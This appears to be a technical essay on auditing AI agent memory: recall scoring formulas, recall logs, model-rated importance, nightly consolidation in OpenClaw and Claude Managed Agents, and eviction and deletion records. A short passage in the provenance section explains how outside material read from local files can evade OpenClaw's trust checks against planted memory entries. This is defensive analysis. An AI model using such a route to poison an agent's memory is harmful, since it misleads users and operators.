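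The definition also gives no unit for $t$, and without one a reader can't recompute the score. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) reuses the curve and measures $t$ in days, as the calculation above does. In weeks, the same entry would have $R = 0.014$ and would survive a cutoff of 0.01. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps the curve but calculates strength as a weighted sum of importance, emotional salience, the number of confirmations and the logarithm of the number of recalls. A serious fact could then last without constant use, provided its importance is set sensibly.

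ACT-R, a long-standing computer model of human cognition, uses a slower kind of decay. Its activation equation is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \epsilon, \qquad B_i = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}$$

$A_i$ is the activation of memory $i$. Its base level, $B_i$, depends on past use, where $n$ is the number of uses, $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use, and $d$ is the decay rate, commonly 0.5. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) explains that the sum in the first equation adds the influence of context. $W_j$ is the attention cue $j$ receives in the current situation, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between that cue and the memory. The last term, $\epsilon$, is random noise.

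Ruth's allergy has two uses, 193 and 60 days ago, so $B = \ln(193^{-0.5} + 60^{-0.5}) = -1.60$. If the system has used the style preference on each of the last ten days, its base level is 1.61. Before the logarithm is taken, the two values differ by a factor of about 25, compared with about 1,200 for the entries' raw recency under the Generative Agents formula. Old memories stay retrievable in ACT-R because doubling the time since a use cuts that use's contribution by only 29%.

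The noise is awkward for an auditor. ACT-R gives the probability of retrieving a memory as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $s$ sets the amount of noise, as *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013) describes. Suppose the word "dinner" adds 1.5 to the allergy's activation, with $\tau = 0$ and $s = 0.25$. The probability is then about 40%. This is a fair description of people, who remember a thing on Monday and not on Tuesday. An assistant that remembers a peanut allergy at two dinners out of five is hard to defend, and nobody can replay its September decision unless the log kept the random draw.

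*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) turns the base level into something more practical:

$$B_i = \log(n_i + 1) - d_i \log(\Delta t_i + 1) + \beta \kappa_i$$

Here $n_i$ counts only successful uses, $\Delta t_i$ is the time since the last qualifying event, and $\kappa_i$ is a salience value with weight $\beta$. The system needs to store one count and one date per entry instead of every past use. It also gives each entry its own decay rate $d_i$. If we ignore salience and count both uses of the allergy entry as successful, its base level is −0.96 with a decay rate of 0.5 and 0.69 with a rate of 0.1. The full score adds relevance, context, usefulness for the task and the authority of the source, and subtracts a penalty for stale or contradictory entries. Operators can set the noise to zero, and according to the paper, each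 term's contribution should remain auditable.

### What a recall log has to keep

To recompute a score, a checker needs the inputs as they were when the system used them. For the formulas above, the recall log should therefore hold these fields:

| Field | What a checker can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Time of the request, and of each candidate's previous recall | Recompute recency |
| The text the system searched with | Recompute relevance |
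| All candidates, with the version of each entry | Repeat the scaling, or see what an entry lost to |
| Raw and scaled value of each component | Tell whether age, wording or a low rating sank the entry |
| Weights, decay rate and time unit in force | Repeat the sum |
| Cutoff: number of entries, minimum score or token limit | Explain why an entry just missed |
| Versions of the embedding and rating models, with the rating prompt | Regenerate relevance and importance |
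| Entries the model received, in order | Compare the ranking with what the model read |

The recall being examined overwrites the time of the previous recall, so the log has to save the old value first. If the September request returns the allergy, the store will then list 12 September as its last recall, with a recency of nearly 1. The log should also record which events reset the last-recall time. In some of the policies that *Measure Before You Manage* tested, automatically placing an entry in the prompt reset this time, so "recently used" could come to mean little more than "recently created".

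Settings can change without anyone editing the code. In *EvolveMem* (2026), a language model diagnoses the memory's failures and can adjust the weights and the half-life of the recency term. If the weights changed between September and December, a checker who applied December's weights to a September request would get the wrong score, even with the correct formula.

The order of operations can also affect the result. The vendor Mem0 offers a decay feature that multiplies an entry's relevance by a factor between 0.3, for an entry idle for weeks, and 1.5, for one recalled today. It applies any minimum score before this multiplication. With a minimum of 0.3, Ruth's allergy passes with 0.41 but may come back with a final score as low as 0.123, which looks like a bug to anyone who sees only the final number. Without a minimum, the style preference can reach 0.135 and outrank the allergy. The stalest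 entry outranks the freshest only if it matches more than five times as well, although Mem0 says that strong matches still win when they are old. Its announcement gives the two ends of the range but not the curve between them, so an outsider can't work out the factor for an entry idle for ten days.

Logging every candidate is expensive in a store with 100,000 entries. Min-max scaling allows a cheaper version, since the lowest and highest value of each component are enough to recompute any one entry's score. An operator could log those six numbers and the top 50 candidates, and rebuild the rest from saved versions of the store when a complaint arrives. Small conventions need writing down as well. When all candidates have the same rating, for instance, the scaling formula divides zero by zero. *Measure Before You Manage* used 0.5 in that case. (A component that never varies in practice contributes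 nothing to the ranking, and is worth looking for.)

With such a log, checking the September decision is mostly arithmetic. The checker repeats the scaling, multiplies by the weights, sorts the candidates, applies the cutoff and compares the result with what the model received. Regenerating the component values is harder. The relevance values can be regenerated if the operator runs a fixed version of the embedding model, as *Measure Before You Manage* did. However, that study's importance ratings came from a hosted model whose exact version it did not pin.

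### When a model supplies the importance

A published formula can still have a language model's opinion as one of its inputs. *SF-AMS* (2026) asks a model to rate each memory by weighing its stability at 30%, its relevance to the user's identity at 25%, frequency of use at 20%, timeliness at 15% and emotional intensity at 10%. The model returns only a single number between 0 and 1, so nobody can tell from it whether the model used those percentages. The prompt also includes just one exchange between user and assistant, so the model has to guess how often the topic comes up.

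It would be better to ask the model for the five values separately and weight them in code. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of how models grade essays, found that when a model scores several qualities in one reply, a common impression influences all the scores. Asking for each score in a separate call halved this effect.

Most of the evidence on how stable such ratings are comes from models rating things other than memories. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models repeat the same judgements three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases, though models did better on some tests involving summaries. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the memory case because it asked models to score, from 0 to 100, how important each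 survey question was for predicting the answer to another. The models' selections were inconsistent, and choosing questions by simple correlations in the survey data gave better predictors.

Running the model at temperature 0, so that it always takes its most likely next token, makes its output more repeatable, but results can still vary. *MemCode* (2026) ran its whole memory pipeline six times at temperature 0 on a hosted model and got between 1,199 and 1,212 of 1,540 questions right. More than 13 answers may have changed between the lowest and highest runs, since gains and losses cancel out in a total.

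The Generative Agents system rates each entry once and stores the number. Others can therefore recompute later scores exactly, and only the first rating depends on chance. If the model could rate Ruth's allergy either 3 or 4, the result of a single call in March determines whether the September menu is safe.

Changing the model is probably a bigger problem than rerunning it. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 2,377 essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. That would be about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, more than the one point that separated a recalled allergy from a missed one. Min-max scaling would cancel a uniform shift if one model had rated the whole store. But a store that rates entries as they arrive ranks March's ratings from one version alongside August's from another.

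Sunkavalli recommends pinning the version and regularly rescoring a fixed set of examples. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five shifts. An operator could do the same with 20 typical memories, including a few serious ones such as allergies, and rerate the whole store if their scores change. Averaging several calls made the essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

Some evidence supports model ratings. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) gave GPT-4o background on a person and asked it to rate 22 of that person's memories. Its ratings fell within one standard deviation of those by 73 human raters. This is encouraging, but one standard deviation is a wide margin, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would give the same ratings again. A coarser scale may also help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that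 models agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale.

Ratings also add expense and delay. In *Measure Before You Manage*, eight coding tasks needed 285 rating calls on top of 198 calls for the work itself, and the ratings did not clearly reduce repeated tool calls compared with keeping the newest items.

Some systems do without such ratings. *MEMOIR* (2026) replaces the rating with a running statistic that it updates by formula, based on which memories contribute to the model's output. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a score with fixed weights over logged facts, such as an entry's age, how often the system retrieved it and whether the task behind it succeeded. OpenClaw also uses fixed weights for promotion. A checker can recompute all of these values from a log. But they are based on past use, so they don't distinguish an allergy that hasn't mattered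 yet from trivia. For a short list of serious categories, I would trust a written rule over either method.

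## Reviewing consolidation before it takes effect

Consolidation is the hardest part of an agent's memory to audit because it replaces evidence with conclusions. A checker can recalculate a wrong salience score from the entries still in the store, but after a wrong merge, the store holds one combined sentence, and the entries that would have exposed the mistake may be gone.

The derived record "Ruth enjoys food and travel and is careful about nuts" does not show whether Ruth's throat closes at a trace of peanut or she has avoided peanuts out of habit since having a rash at age six. The next consolidation may then use this sentence as its evidence and shorten it to "Ruth enjoys food and travel".

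A reviewer therefore needs the old entries, the new ones and the conversations behind them, ideally before the agent starts using the result. The open-source agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents both document consolidation in unusual detail. Both call it dreaming, and OpenAI uses the same name for ChatGPT's background memory process. OpenClaw normally rewrites its memory overnight and keeps the earlier version so it can be checked. Claude Managed Agents writes a separate copy, which takes effect only if the operator adopts it.

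### How OpenClaw ranks candidates

OpenClaw's agent writes observations into daily notes, one text file per date, and keeps lasting memories in a file named MEMORY.md. Promoting an observation to MEMORY.md greatly affects later recall. According to OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference*, search halves the relevance of a daily note every 30 days, while entries in MEMORY.md don't decay. If Ruth's allergy were still only in the note of 3 March, a search on 12 September would multiply its relevance by $2^{-193/30}$, or about 0.012.

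A scheduled job runs at 3 a.m. by default. OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, in its version of 23 November 2026, divides the job into three phases:

1. The light phase reads recent notes, conversation transcripts and records of what earlier searches returned. It removes duplicates and sets candidate lines aside.
2. The REM phase, named after the stage of sleep, looks for recurring themes and writes reflections on them.
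3. The deep phase scores the candidates and promotes those that qualify. Only this phase can write to MEMORY.md.

The score is a weighted sum of six signals. This is the calculation for an invented candidate:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the entry matched when searches returned it | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Frequency | How many short-term signals it has collected | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
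| Query diversity | How many different queries returned it | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Multi-day recurrence | Whether it came up on several days | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Conceptual richness | How many concept tags its text and file path yield | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.767** |

A candidate then has to pass all three gates, which by default are a score of at least 0.75, at least three recalls, and at least three distinct queries.

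The score also depends on the night it is calculated. If recency follows a plain exponential curve with the documented half-life of 14 days, a value of 0.9 means the entry is about two days old. With the other signals unchanged, the total drops below 0.75 less than three days later. The light and REM phases can also add a small boost that fades with time, but the documentation doesn't give its size. An operator can see the breakdown for a single candidate by running `openclaw memory promote-explain "peanut"`, which searches for the candidate by its text.

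Like other scores based on past use, this one does not account for how serious a fact is. Suppose Ruth's allergy came up in two searches in March and then not again until the dinner in September. It would fail the recall gate whatever its score, and the default maximum age for candidates is 30 days. Ruth can avoid this by asking the agent to remember the allergy. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a user's direct request can reach MEMORY.md without waiting for promotion.

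### How the rule changed between April and November

The 9 July version of OpenClaw's *Memory* gives different default thresholds for the manual promotion command (0.75, three recalls, two queries) and the nightly sweep (0.8, three recalls, three queries). The example candidate could therefore pass in an operator's preview and fail in that night's sweep. The current version gives 0.75, three recalls and three queries for both.

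The formula had already changed by then. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)*, from 4 April, used four signals, with weights of 0.35 for frequency, 0.35 for relevance, and 0.15 each for diversity and recency. The same candidate, with enough recalls and queries to pass those gates, would have fared as follows:

| Documentation | Signals | Score | Threshold, nightly sweep | Result | Default | How promoted entries are written |
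|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April | 4 | 0.820 | 0.75 | Promoted | Off | Code appends them |
| 8–9 July | 6 | 0.767 | 0.80 | Rejected | Off | Code appends them |
| 23 November | 6 | 0.767 | 0.75 | Promoted | On | A model chooses what to add, merge or replace |

Even the April threshold depended on the mode. The nightly mode's default was 0.75, but a mode that ran every six hours required 0.85 and would have rejected the candidate.

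The definition of query diversity in OpenClaw's *Dreaming* changed between July and November, which is easy to miss because the name and the weight of 0.15 stayed the same. The July version counted distinct combinations of query and day, while the November version counts distinct queries from interactive sessions. An entry that the same question brought up on five days could have scored well in July but would score badly now. The June version also said that personal and sensitive content would be redacted from transcripts before dreaming read them, whereas the November version warns that the software does not mask secrets in transcripts.

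OpenClaw also moved the records behind the scores. In April, it kept recall counts, scores and query hashes in a JSON file inside the agent's workspace, which anyone could open in a text editor. These records are now in an SQLite database, so people need to know how to query it to read them. But the database also lets the software keep labels for an entry's source in columns that the model can't change by writing text. OpenClaw had documented these labels by 29 July, along with the model's new role after the gates.

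The change of default probably affects the most people. Until at least July an operator had to turn dreaming on, and presumably knew about it. By late October the software ran it unless someone turned it off. If an operator installed OpenClaw in spring and kept updating it, a model may now be reorganizing the agent's memory every night. Anyone explaining an old promotion therefore needs to know which release made it and what the settings were, since today's documentation may be wrong for that release.

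### Checking where a candidate came from

Before ranking, OpenClaw removes candidates from sources it doesn't trust. Each indexed piece of text belongs to one of four classes:

- *Owner* text is what the owner typed in a trusted channel.
- *Agent* text is what the agent derived from the owner's text.
- *Untrusted* text comes from outside, such as web pages, tool output or other people in a group chat.
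- *System* text consists of runtime instructions.

Only the first two can be promoted, however often searches return the others. The software checks the class again before it writes. It also takes no candidates from background sessions, and it marks text that came from memory so that repeatedly recalling a fact doesn't store it again as new memories. Checks of this kind are partly meant to guard against planted false entries, although OpenClaw's *Provenance* doesn't claim that they stop every attempt.

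The check is deliberately strict and can exclude true facts. Once the agent has read a web page, everything it writes until the user's next message counts as untrusted. If Ruth asks for a satay recipe from the web and the agent then writes "Ruth is allergic to peanuts, so I left out the sauce", that line can't be promoted, though her own message still can be.

Daily notes carry a similar risk. When a conversation grows too long, the agent saves details it has not yet recorded to the day's note before condensing the conversation, and the whole file receives the class of its least trusted content. An allergy that Ruth stated herself may then become ineligible because the same file contains a restaurant review.

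The check can also let outside material through, because it depends on tools declaring that their results came from the network, and a tool that reads local files doesn't declare this. If the agent downloads a document in one turn and reads it from disk in the next, the check may treat what the agent writes about the document as agent text.

Operators usually look for a missing promotion with promote-explain, but that command never shows entries from untrusted or system sources. If a search for "peanut" finds nothing, the agent may never have written the fact down, or the source check may have removed it. An operator should therefore check the entry's source class first.

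### What the model may change

Candidates that pass the gates go to a language model together with the current MEMORY.md. The model has no tools. It decides which candidates to add, which to merge with existing entries, and which should replace an entry that is out of date. In the November documentation it returns only these decisions, and ordinary code then builds the file from the candidates' own text. (In late October, OpenClaw described the model as producing a revised file, which would give it much more freedom over the wording.)

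This limits how far the model can drift from the evidence. It can't invent "careful about nuts" if no candidate contains those words. However, the candidate may be the agent's paraphrase of what Ruth wrote, so an error in the daily note is copied into MEMORY.md. A merge can also lose detail. Suppose MEMORY.md has "Ruth is allergic to peanuts and carries an injector", and the new candidate is "Ruth can't eat peanuts". If the model merges them and the code uses the candidate's text, MEMORY.md no longer mentions the injector.

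Code accepts the new file only if it passes several checks:

- The model's reply has the expected structure.
- Every promoted candidate keeps a reference to the lines of the daily note it came from.
- The file stays within its size limit.
- No more than 25% of the earlier entries are gone.
- Nobody has changed MEMORY.md since the software prepared the model's input.

If a check fails, OpenClaw appends the candidates to the end of the file instead. If they don't fit, it leaves the file unchanged and keeps the candidates for a later night.

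The 25% limit keeps the model from removing half the memory at once, but it doesn't protect any particular entry. In a file of 40 entries, the model may remove ten in one night, and the allergy could be one of them. The limit also applies to each night separately, so four nights of maximum removals would reduce 40 entries to 14 if no new ones were added. An operator can lower the fraction, but a list of entries that the model may never merge or remove would better protect serious facts. The documented checks include no such list.

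### What OpenClaw leaves for a reviewer

Before each rewrite, OpenClaw saves the previous MEMORY.md in its database. It also logs the number of added, merged and replaced entries in DREAMS.md, with short extracts showing the changes. A reviewer can compare the old and new files and follow the line references back to the daily notes. The saved copies rotate, so an operator who may face questions months later should keep separate backups. Version control for the workspace would provide these and also record edits that the agent or a person makes outside dreaming.

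According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, when entries are merged, code also passes their source sessions to the surviving entry, and the model never handles these records. If the allergy came from sessions in March and May, the merged entry should list both. Handwritten notes, direct edits and entries from before source tracking began may have no recorded source.

DREAMS.md also contains a diary, a model's short narrative of the night's work. The diary is the easiest part to read but the weakest evidence, because it is more generated text. The counts and extracts are more useful.

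For rejected candidates, the nightly report gives only the number in each category, without their text or source. It covers only candidates that reached promotion, so anything OpenClaw excluded during ranking isn't counted. If the report lists four rejections, Ruth's allergy may be one of them or may have been dropped earlier. Leaving out the text keeps private information from being copied into another file, but an operator has to suspect a particular omission before looking for it.

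Promote-explain then helps only while the entry is still a candidate. An operator could run it every week for a few important facts and save the output. Most of these commands require stopping the Gateway, OpenClaw's background server, which makes frequent checks inconvenient.

An operator can review promotions before they happen by running `openclaw memory promote`, which lists the candidates without writing anything. Adding `--apply` appends them to MEMORY.md. An operator who wants to approve each promotion can pause the nightly job, which OpenClaw leaves paused, and run the command by hand. Pausing looks safer than turning dreaming off because, according to the documentation, searches feed the promotion records only while dreaming is on. But pausing also stops the light and REM phases from contributing to the score, since they belong to the same job. And because the manual command only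 appends, its preview doesn't show which old entries the nightly model would have merged or replaced.

### How Claude writes a copy for review

In Claude Managed Agents, the agent sees a memory store as a directory of text files, and every change to a file adds a version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, redaction is the only way to alter a version. It blanks the text, file path, size and hash (a fingerprint of the content). The version remains, with the time of the redaction, so a reviewer can see that something was there but not what it was.

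A version's recorded author can be a person, an API key, a service account or a session. When an agent writes a file, the version records the agent's session but not the user who started it, so tracing a line to Ruth takes one more lookup. An update that changes nothing does not create a new version.

Consolidation is a separate job. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, which describes the feature as a research preview in November 2026, it works like this:

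1. The operator chooses a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a Claude model. The operator can also give instructions, such as which content to leave unchanged.
2. The platform copies the store.
3. Claude reads the store and the sessions, then reorganizes the copy. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds new insights.
4. The operator reviews the copy, which is an ordinary memory store, and either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

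Claude never changes the original store. If the job fails or the operator cancels it, the unfinished copy is still available to inspect. The platform also keeps a transcript of the run, which shows what Claude read and wrote. OpenClaw, by contrast, doesn't keep the session in which its model makes the choices.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| New memory takes effect | The same night | When the operator attaches the copy |
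| Selection of new material | Published weights and gates, then a model | A model |
| Limits on the model | Checks in code | The operator's instructions |
| Earlier state | Saved copy of MEMORY.md, for a time | Untouched original store, with versions |
| Record of the run | Counts and short extracts | Transcript |

OpenClaw makes it easier to explain why an entry qualified for promotion, while Claude makes it easier to stop a bad merge if somebody reads the copy. An operator who attaches every new copy automatically loses most of this advantage, though the original remains available if something goes wrong.

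Suppose the operator of Ruth's assistant runs such a job in July. A useful review would start by comparing the two folders with an ordinary file-comparison tool. Claude may have moved lines between files, so if the allergy line seems to be missing, the reviewer should search the whole copy for "peanut" before concluding that it is lost. The reviewer should then check that every new statement has support in the original store or the chosen sessions, which is a limited search because there are at most 100 sessions. The transcript helps because it shows whether Claude opened the session in which Ruth mentioned the allergy.

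If one entry is wrong, the reviewer should edit it directly in the copy. Anthropic warns that instructions aimed at a particular sentence generally produce no change, because the process synthesizes the material as a whole. A broader instruction, such as one to preserve health information, is more likely to work, but it may still fail, so the reviewer has to check the result.

Even with a careful review, an operator can lose data in two ways. First, a job may take hours, and the copy won't include anything the agent writes to the original store after the platform has copied it. The reviewer should check the original for versions newer than the start of the job and carry those changes over. Second, the operator may delete the old store after adoption because it looks redundant. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* notes that deleting a store removes all its versions. The history of the allergy entry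 before July would be lost, so the operator should archive the old store instead.

### What a comparison of versions doesn't explain

The comparison might show that "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" became "Ruth is careful about nuts", but not why. Ruth may have told the assistant in June that a doctor had found no allergy, or Claude may have combined several remarks about food. The reviewer can often tell which happened by reading the transcript. If nothing Claude read mentions a doctor, the new wording has no support and the reviewer can restore the old one. If there is such a remark, the reviewer still has to judge whether it justifies the change.

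A comparison also shows only text that exists in at least one version. If Ruth wrote in May that satay makes her throat swell and neither store mentions it, the comparison won't reveal the omission, and the reviewer would have to read the May session to notice it. Reading every session would defeat the purpose, but a sample of five or ten would give some idea of how much the process misses. A dream that covers only the latest 100 sessions has a related limitation, since it can reword an old entry without reading the conversation the entry came from.

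One good result is weak evidence that the next will be good, because a model's decisions can vary between runs and versions. An operator could check for variation between runs by running the job twice on the same store and sessions and comparing the two copies. Entries that differ in substance deserve the closest reading. The second run doubles the cost, which Anthropic says grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions, so it makes sense to start with a small batch.

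Finally, the comparison covers only the memory, not the agent's behaviour. A shorter entry may be accurate and still lead to a worse dinner menu, since agents can misread condensed summaries. A reviewer would therefore learn more from comparing the menus than from comparing two versions of the entry. In July, OpenClaw documented an experimental check, called a shadow trial, that came closer to testing behaviour. It compared an answer produced without the candidate memory to one that could use it, then recommended promoting, deferring or rejecting the candidate. The trial only wrote a report and never changed MEMORY.md. Unfortunately, the November documentation of dreaming no longer describes it.

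### Whether consolidation improves recall

Reviewing consolidation is worthwhile only if consolidation helps. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft by removing parts of a memory system and measuring the effect. Their design borrows "sleep-phase consolidation" from neuroscience. By default, a job runs every six hours, scores new events, promotes the top 20%, keeps the middle 60% and marks the bottom 20% for removal. Because these shares are fixed, a fifth of the events are marked for removal even on a day when all of them matter.

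The design also offers another way to review a conclusion before it takes effect, which is to wait. A new summary enters long-term memory with a low activation that rises over time:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - 168)/48}}$$

Here $t$ is in hours. Activation starts at about 0.03 and reaches the retrieval threshold of 0.5 after a week and 0.97 after two. The original record remains available in the meantime. An operator could use the first week to read the new summaries, although the summaries may already affect how the system ranks other memories. Kerestecioglu and colleagues set activation to 1 throughout their experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how well this delay works.

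Their main test used LongMemEval, with about 50 sessions behind each question. They compared plain retrieval from the raw conversations with several forms of consolidation:

| Memory | Preference questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations | 56.7% | 78.4% |
| Duplicates removed | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| Similar turns merged into summaries | 56.7% | 48.4% |

Removing duplicates raised the score on preference questions by 13.3 points, the paper's most striking result for a personal assistant. But there were only 30 such questions, so the gain is four more correct answers, and Kerestecioglu and colleagues report that it isn't statistically significant. Over all 500 questions, the system got eight fewer right, which is also within the margin of error. On questions that combine several sessions, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.7%.

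The gain disappeared in the longer test, which had 475 sessions per question. With the largest memory budget, 200,000 tokens, both systems scored 53.3% on preferences. Overall, consolidation scored 70.1% and raw retrieval 71.2%, even though the consolidated system could retrieve 35 items per question and the raw one only ten. With a budget of 25,000 tokens, consolidation fell to 38.8%. Each figure comes from a single run.

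Kerestecioglu and colleagues argue that LongMemEval suits their design badly because its conversations contain little repetition, which is a fair point about duplicates. They also attribute the poor results of reconsolidation, which updates a memory when the system retrieves it, to the benchmark's avoidance of contradictions between sessions. That explanation is harder to accept because one of the benchmark's categories asks about facts that changed. On those questions, the system scored 80.8% with reconsolidation, 83.3% without it and 84.6% with raw retrieval.

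Another test used a stream of 120,000 events from the issue tracker of the code editor VS Code, where the same things happen over and over. After consolidation and forgetting, the store was 58% smaller, and 97.2% of what remained was judged worth keeping because later activity referred to it, compared with 75.4% when the system kept everything. This is good evidence that the method can clear out noise. It doesn't show whether an agent would work better with the smaller store, because the test didn't involve asking any questions. The 97.2% figure also gives little indication of how many useful events the system threw away.

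The tested system differed from the design in ways that matter to an auditor. The published weights give recency 0.25, but the experiments used 0.019 after calibration on generated conversations. Message length received 0.363 and position in the conversation 0.325. Favouring long messages may work well on average, but it could remove short, important ones such as "I'm allergic to peanuts". However, consolidation in the experiments used fixed calculations without a language model, so anyone with the embeddings and settings could recompute which entries it removed.

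The clearest result is that accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell from 94.6% to 39.3% when the system merged similar turns into summaries. Kerestecioglu and colleagues conclude that consolidation should remove duplicates but not summarize. They tested only one way of merging, and a capable model that chose merges carefully would presumably do better. Still, a reviewer with limited time should spend it on the merged entries, and an operator should keep the originals until someone has reviewed those entries.

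## Demoting, forgetting and deleting with a record

Keeping every original entry makes mistakes easier to repair, but few operators can keep everything. Stores have size limits, old entries crowd newer ones out of search results, and users sometimes want the agent to forget. To Ruth, a low rank, a demotion, an eviction and a deletion all look like forgetting, so an operator needs records that show which one happened.

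### Telling the four apart

| What happened | Where the entry is | Record that identifies the event |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked too low | In the store, unchanged | Recall log with the entry's score and the cutoff |
| Demoted | In the store, in a lower tier | The tier change, its date and the values that triggered it, plus the tiers that recall searched |
| Evicted | Gone | The rule, the entry's score, and the store's size and limit at the time |
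| Deleted on request | Gone, and meant to stay gone | The request, its date, and every derived record the deletion reached |

An operator should first search for the entry by its ID, since consolidation may have changed its wording. If the entry is still there, the recall log usually shows why the agent didn't recall it. Either the allergy is listed as a candidate with a score below the cutoff, or it isn't listed because recall never searched its tier. If the entry is gone, the operator needs a tombstone, a small record the system leaves when it removes an entry. Without one, the operator can't tell whether the entry was evicted, deleted or never written.

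The difference matters because an operator should restore an allergy record that the system evicted by mistake, but not one that Ruth asked the agent to forget. An operator can also undo deletions by accident, since restoring Monday's backup after a crash on Friday brings back everything that users deleted in between. The list of deletion requests therefore has to be stored outside the backup, so that the operator can reapply it after restoring.

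Fading doesn't delete an entry either. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a forgetting design from China Mobile, treats passive decay and active deletion as separate mechanisms. Its decay formula is a forgetting curve like MemoryBank's and never reaches zero, so an entry that only decays is demoted, however long Ruth waits.

### Eviction rules and the entry nobody recalls

Suppose the store has room for only three entries, and in September Ruth mentions a new job. The agent last recalled her allergy on 14 July, the Lisbon trip on 2 September and her preferred style yesterday. Evicting either the oldest entry or the least recently used one would remove the allergy entry, which dates from March.

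*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) shows that the second rule is the best possible one if an entry's usefulness falls exponentially with the time since its last use. Notes on a half-finished spreadsheet fit that assumption reasonably well, but a record of someone's allergy remains just as useful after months without being used.

Time decay with a cutoff can remove the entry even when there is plenty of space. With a half-life of 30 days and a cutoff of 0.01, an entry lasts about 199 days without use. The entry for Ruth's allergy would be removed in late January, and a fact that comes up once a year would always be removed before its next use.

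Evicting the lowest score first allows for importance, but only if the score measures it well. Alqithami's memory design, MaRS, uses this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{U - \lambda s}{w}$$

Here $U$ is an estimate of usefulness based on recency, frequency of use, similarity to current goals and other signals. The entry's privacy sensitivity, $s$, runs from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for it, and $w$ is the entry's length in tokens. These are invented values for Ruth's store:

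| Entry | $U$ | $s$ | $w$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Trip | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Style | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

With the privacy penalty, the allergy is removed first instead of the trip because it is health information, even though it is the most useful entry and the shortest. Such a penalty makes sense for sensitive details that nobody needs, but it's dangerous for details that keep a user safe.

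MaRS doesn't evict facts that an active goal depends on unless an equivalent summary exists, and it lets users pin entries. The first safeguard doesn't help Ruth much, because the goal of planning a dinner only exists from September and the allergy record has to survive until then. Pinning would work if she thought to do it. An operator could also pin a few categories by default, such as allergies and standing instructions, and demote those entries rather than evict them when space runs out. Pinned entries need their own size limit, or they will eventually fill the store.

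Averages can hide this kind of loss. Gu and colleagues report keeping more than 70% of high-value content in tests on data from China Mobile's customer assistant, which could still mean losing nearly three valuable entries in ten.

### StageMem: postponing the decision

Under all these rules, the system has to judge an entry before anyone knows whether it will matter. *StageMem* (Han, 2026) tries to delay that judgement. New entries start in a small transient tier and can move to a working tier, then to a durable one. Each entry has a confidence score and a strength score. Confidence estimates how reliable the content is, and it rises with supporting evidence and falls with conflicting evidence. Strength measures how important it is to keep the entry, and it rises when the system recalls or otherwise reinforces the entry.

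Entries stay where they are until a tier is full. The system then promotes an entry only if both its confidence and its strength reach that tier's thresholds. Eviction becomes stricter in the deeper tiers. An auditor can also learn more from two scores than from one. An entry evicted with high confidence and low strength was trusted but rarely used, as Ruth's allergy would be. One evicted with low confidence may have been contradicted.

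Han tested this with a scripted stream of observations. Many of them look worth storing, but only one later proves important. The rivals named after existing systems are Han's own approximations of them:

| Memory | Recall of the important item | Capacity filled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| StageMem | 1.00 | 31% |
| Flat store without tiers | 1.00 | 100% |
| MemGPT-style | 1.00 | 69% |
| HiMem-style | 1.00 | 54% |
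| Mem0-style | 0.00 | 8% |
| MemoryBank-style | 0.00 | 8% |

The designs that failed had kept very little. StageMem and the flat store both kept the important item, so StageMem's advantage was that it used less space. The perfect scores are less impressive because the test is deterministic and largely repeats one situation. Recall also stayed at 1.00 when Han merged confidence and strength into a single number, and that version filled only 23% of the capacity. The test therefore gives no reason to think two numbers are needed to keep the item.

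Facts that are rarely needed but vital are still a problem. The importance of the item in Han's test eventually becomes clear, but between March and the dinner there may be no sign that Ruth's allergy matters. If nothing reinforces that memory, the system could remove it from the transient tier the first time that tier fills.

### What MaRS records

MaRS is more useful to an auditor for its records than for its eviction rules. Every change to the store produces a log entry with these fields:

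- the operation (insert, evict, summarize or access)
- the rule in force and its parameters
- the values behind the decision, such as age, frequency of use, similarity to the current goal and sensitivity
- the resulting score
- a short explanation, such as "evicted due to low density and high sensitivity", where density means the score per token
- a short hash of the content, in place of the text

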